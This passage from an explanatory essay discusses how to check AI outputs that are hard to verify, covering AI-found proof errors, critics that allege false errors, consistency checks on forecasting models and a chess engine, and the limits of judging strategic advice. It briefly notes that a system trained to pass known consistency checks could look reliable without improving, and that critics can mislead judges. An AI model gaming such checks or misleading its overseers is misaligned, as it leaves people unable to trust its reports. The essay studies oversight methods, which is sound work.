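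In the audit of the *Annals* theorems, models helped the team find 11 mistakes it had missed. The 50 formal statements had already passed human review when the models flagged particular lines that might be wrong, and the team could check each of those lines directly. The team reports no further mistakes since publication, which is encouraging, but any search for errors can miss some.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a case in which AI help failed. GPT-6 Pro repaired an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. The tool also reportedly found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed internal review, though their main conclusions survived. A judge relying on the earlier reviews would have been overconfident.

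Critics can also mislead a judge by alleging errors that aren't there. In the experiment by Marro and colleagues, the panels and people upheld about 96% of the challenges to answers. But the paper's totals imply that people rejected roughly a third of the few challenges that reached them, so a judge who simply trusted the critic would have been wrong about many of the hardest cases.

### Contradictions as proof of error

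Consistency checks, which compare a system's answers with one another, need neither critics nor an answer key. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts the 2026 football World Cup. If it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. If it gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by 5 points or more. The tester knows this before the tournament starts, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

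The experiments date from 2023, and the language models in them are now obsolete. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. A harder check compared its probabilities for two events with its probabilities for each event given the other, and GPT-4 failed it 58.8% of the time. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 denied bail but approved it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record.

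Stronger systems contradict themselves less often, so testers have to search harder. One test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, and 200,000 positions where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the engine's evaluation by more than a quarter of the full scale in only 0.09% of cases. Letting it search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check. An algorithm that looked for positions where the engine fails found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. An engine that rarely fails on random positions can therefore still have many failures that a determined opponent could find.

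Passing the checks is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes/no question is useless, yet it never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite or about two phrasings of one question, and it passes the check on conditional forecasts. Checking that the chances of all the teams add up to 100% would expose it, but each check catches only the mistakes it was designed for. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failures on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on rephrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trained a system to pass the known checks could make it look more reliable without improving its forecasts.

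### Strategy and long-range advice

Advice can also change what it predicts, which makes even a consistency check unreliable. Suppose someone asks a respected adviser whether a bank will survive the year. If the adviser says no, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the adviser says yes, they leave it there and the bank survives. The two answers contradict each other, yet either would be correct if the adviser gave it. Fluri and colleagues say their method doesn't account for such cases.

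Critics also have trouble exposing errors of judgment. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to enter a new market. A reviewer can check the market figures and the arithmetic, and a critic can point out a competitor that the plan overlooks. But a bad plan may contain no false statement, only a poor judgment about which considerations matter most, and no counterexample can prove that the judgment is poor. Marro and colleagues caution against extending their method to areas without checkable errors, and say its use remains an open question in areas such as policy analysis and ethical reasoning.

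Waiting for the result helps less than it does with a forecast. The company may need ten years to learn how the decision turned out, and it will never see what would have happened if it had stayed out. A good plan can fail through bad luck, and few companies make enough such decisions for luck to average out. Testers can usefully score the parts of the advice that can be checked against later events, such as predictions of next year's sales, but this tests short-term forecasting. An adviser who is good at that may still choose badly between two ten-year plans. Experts checking the choice itself have to rely on the same kind of judgment as the system, so there is no reason to expect them to make fewer mistakes than it does.
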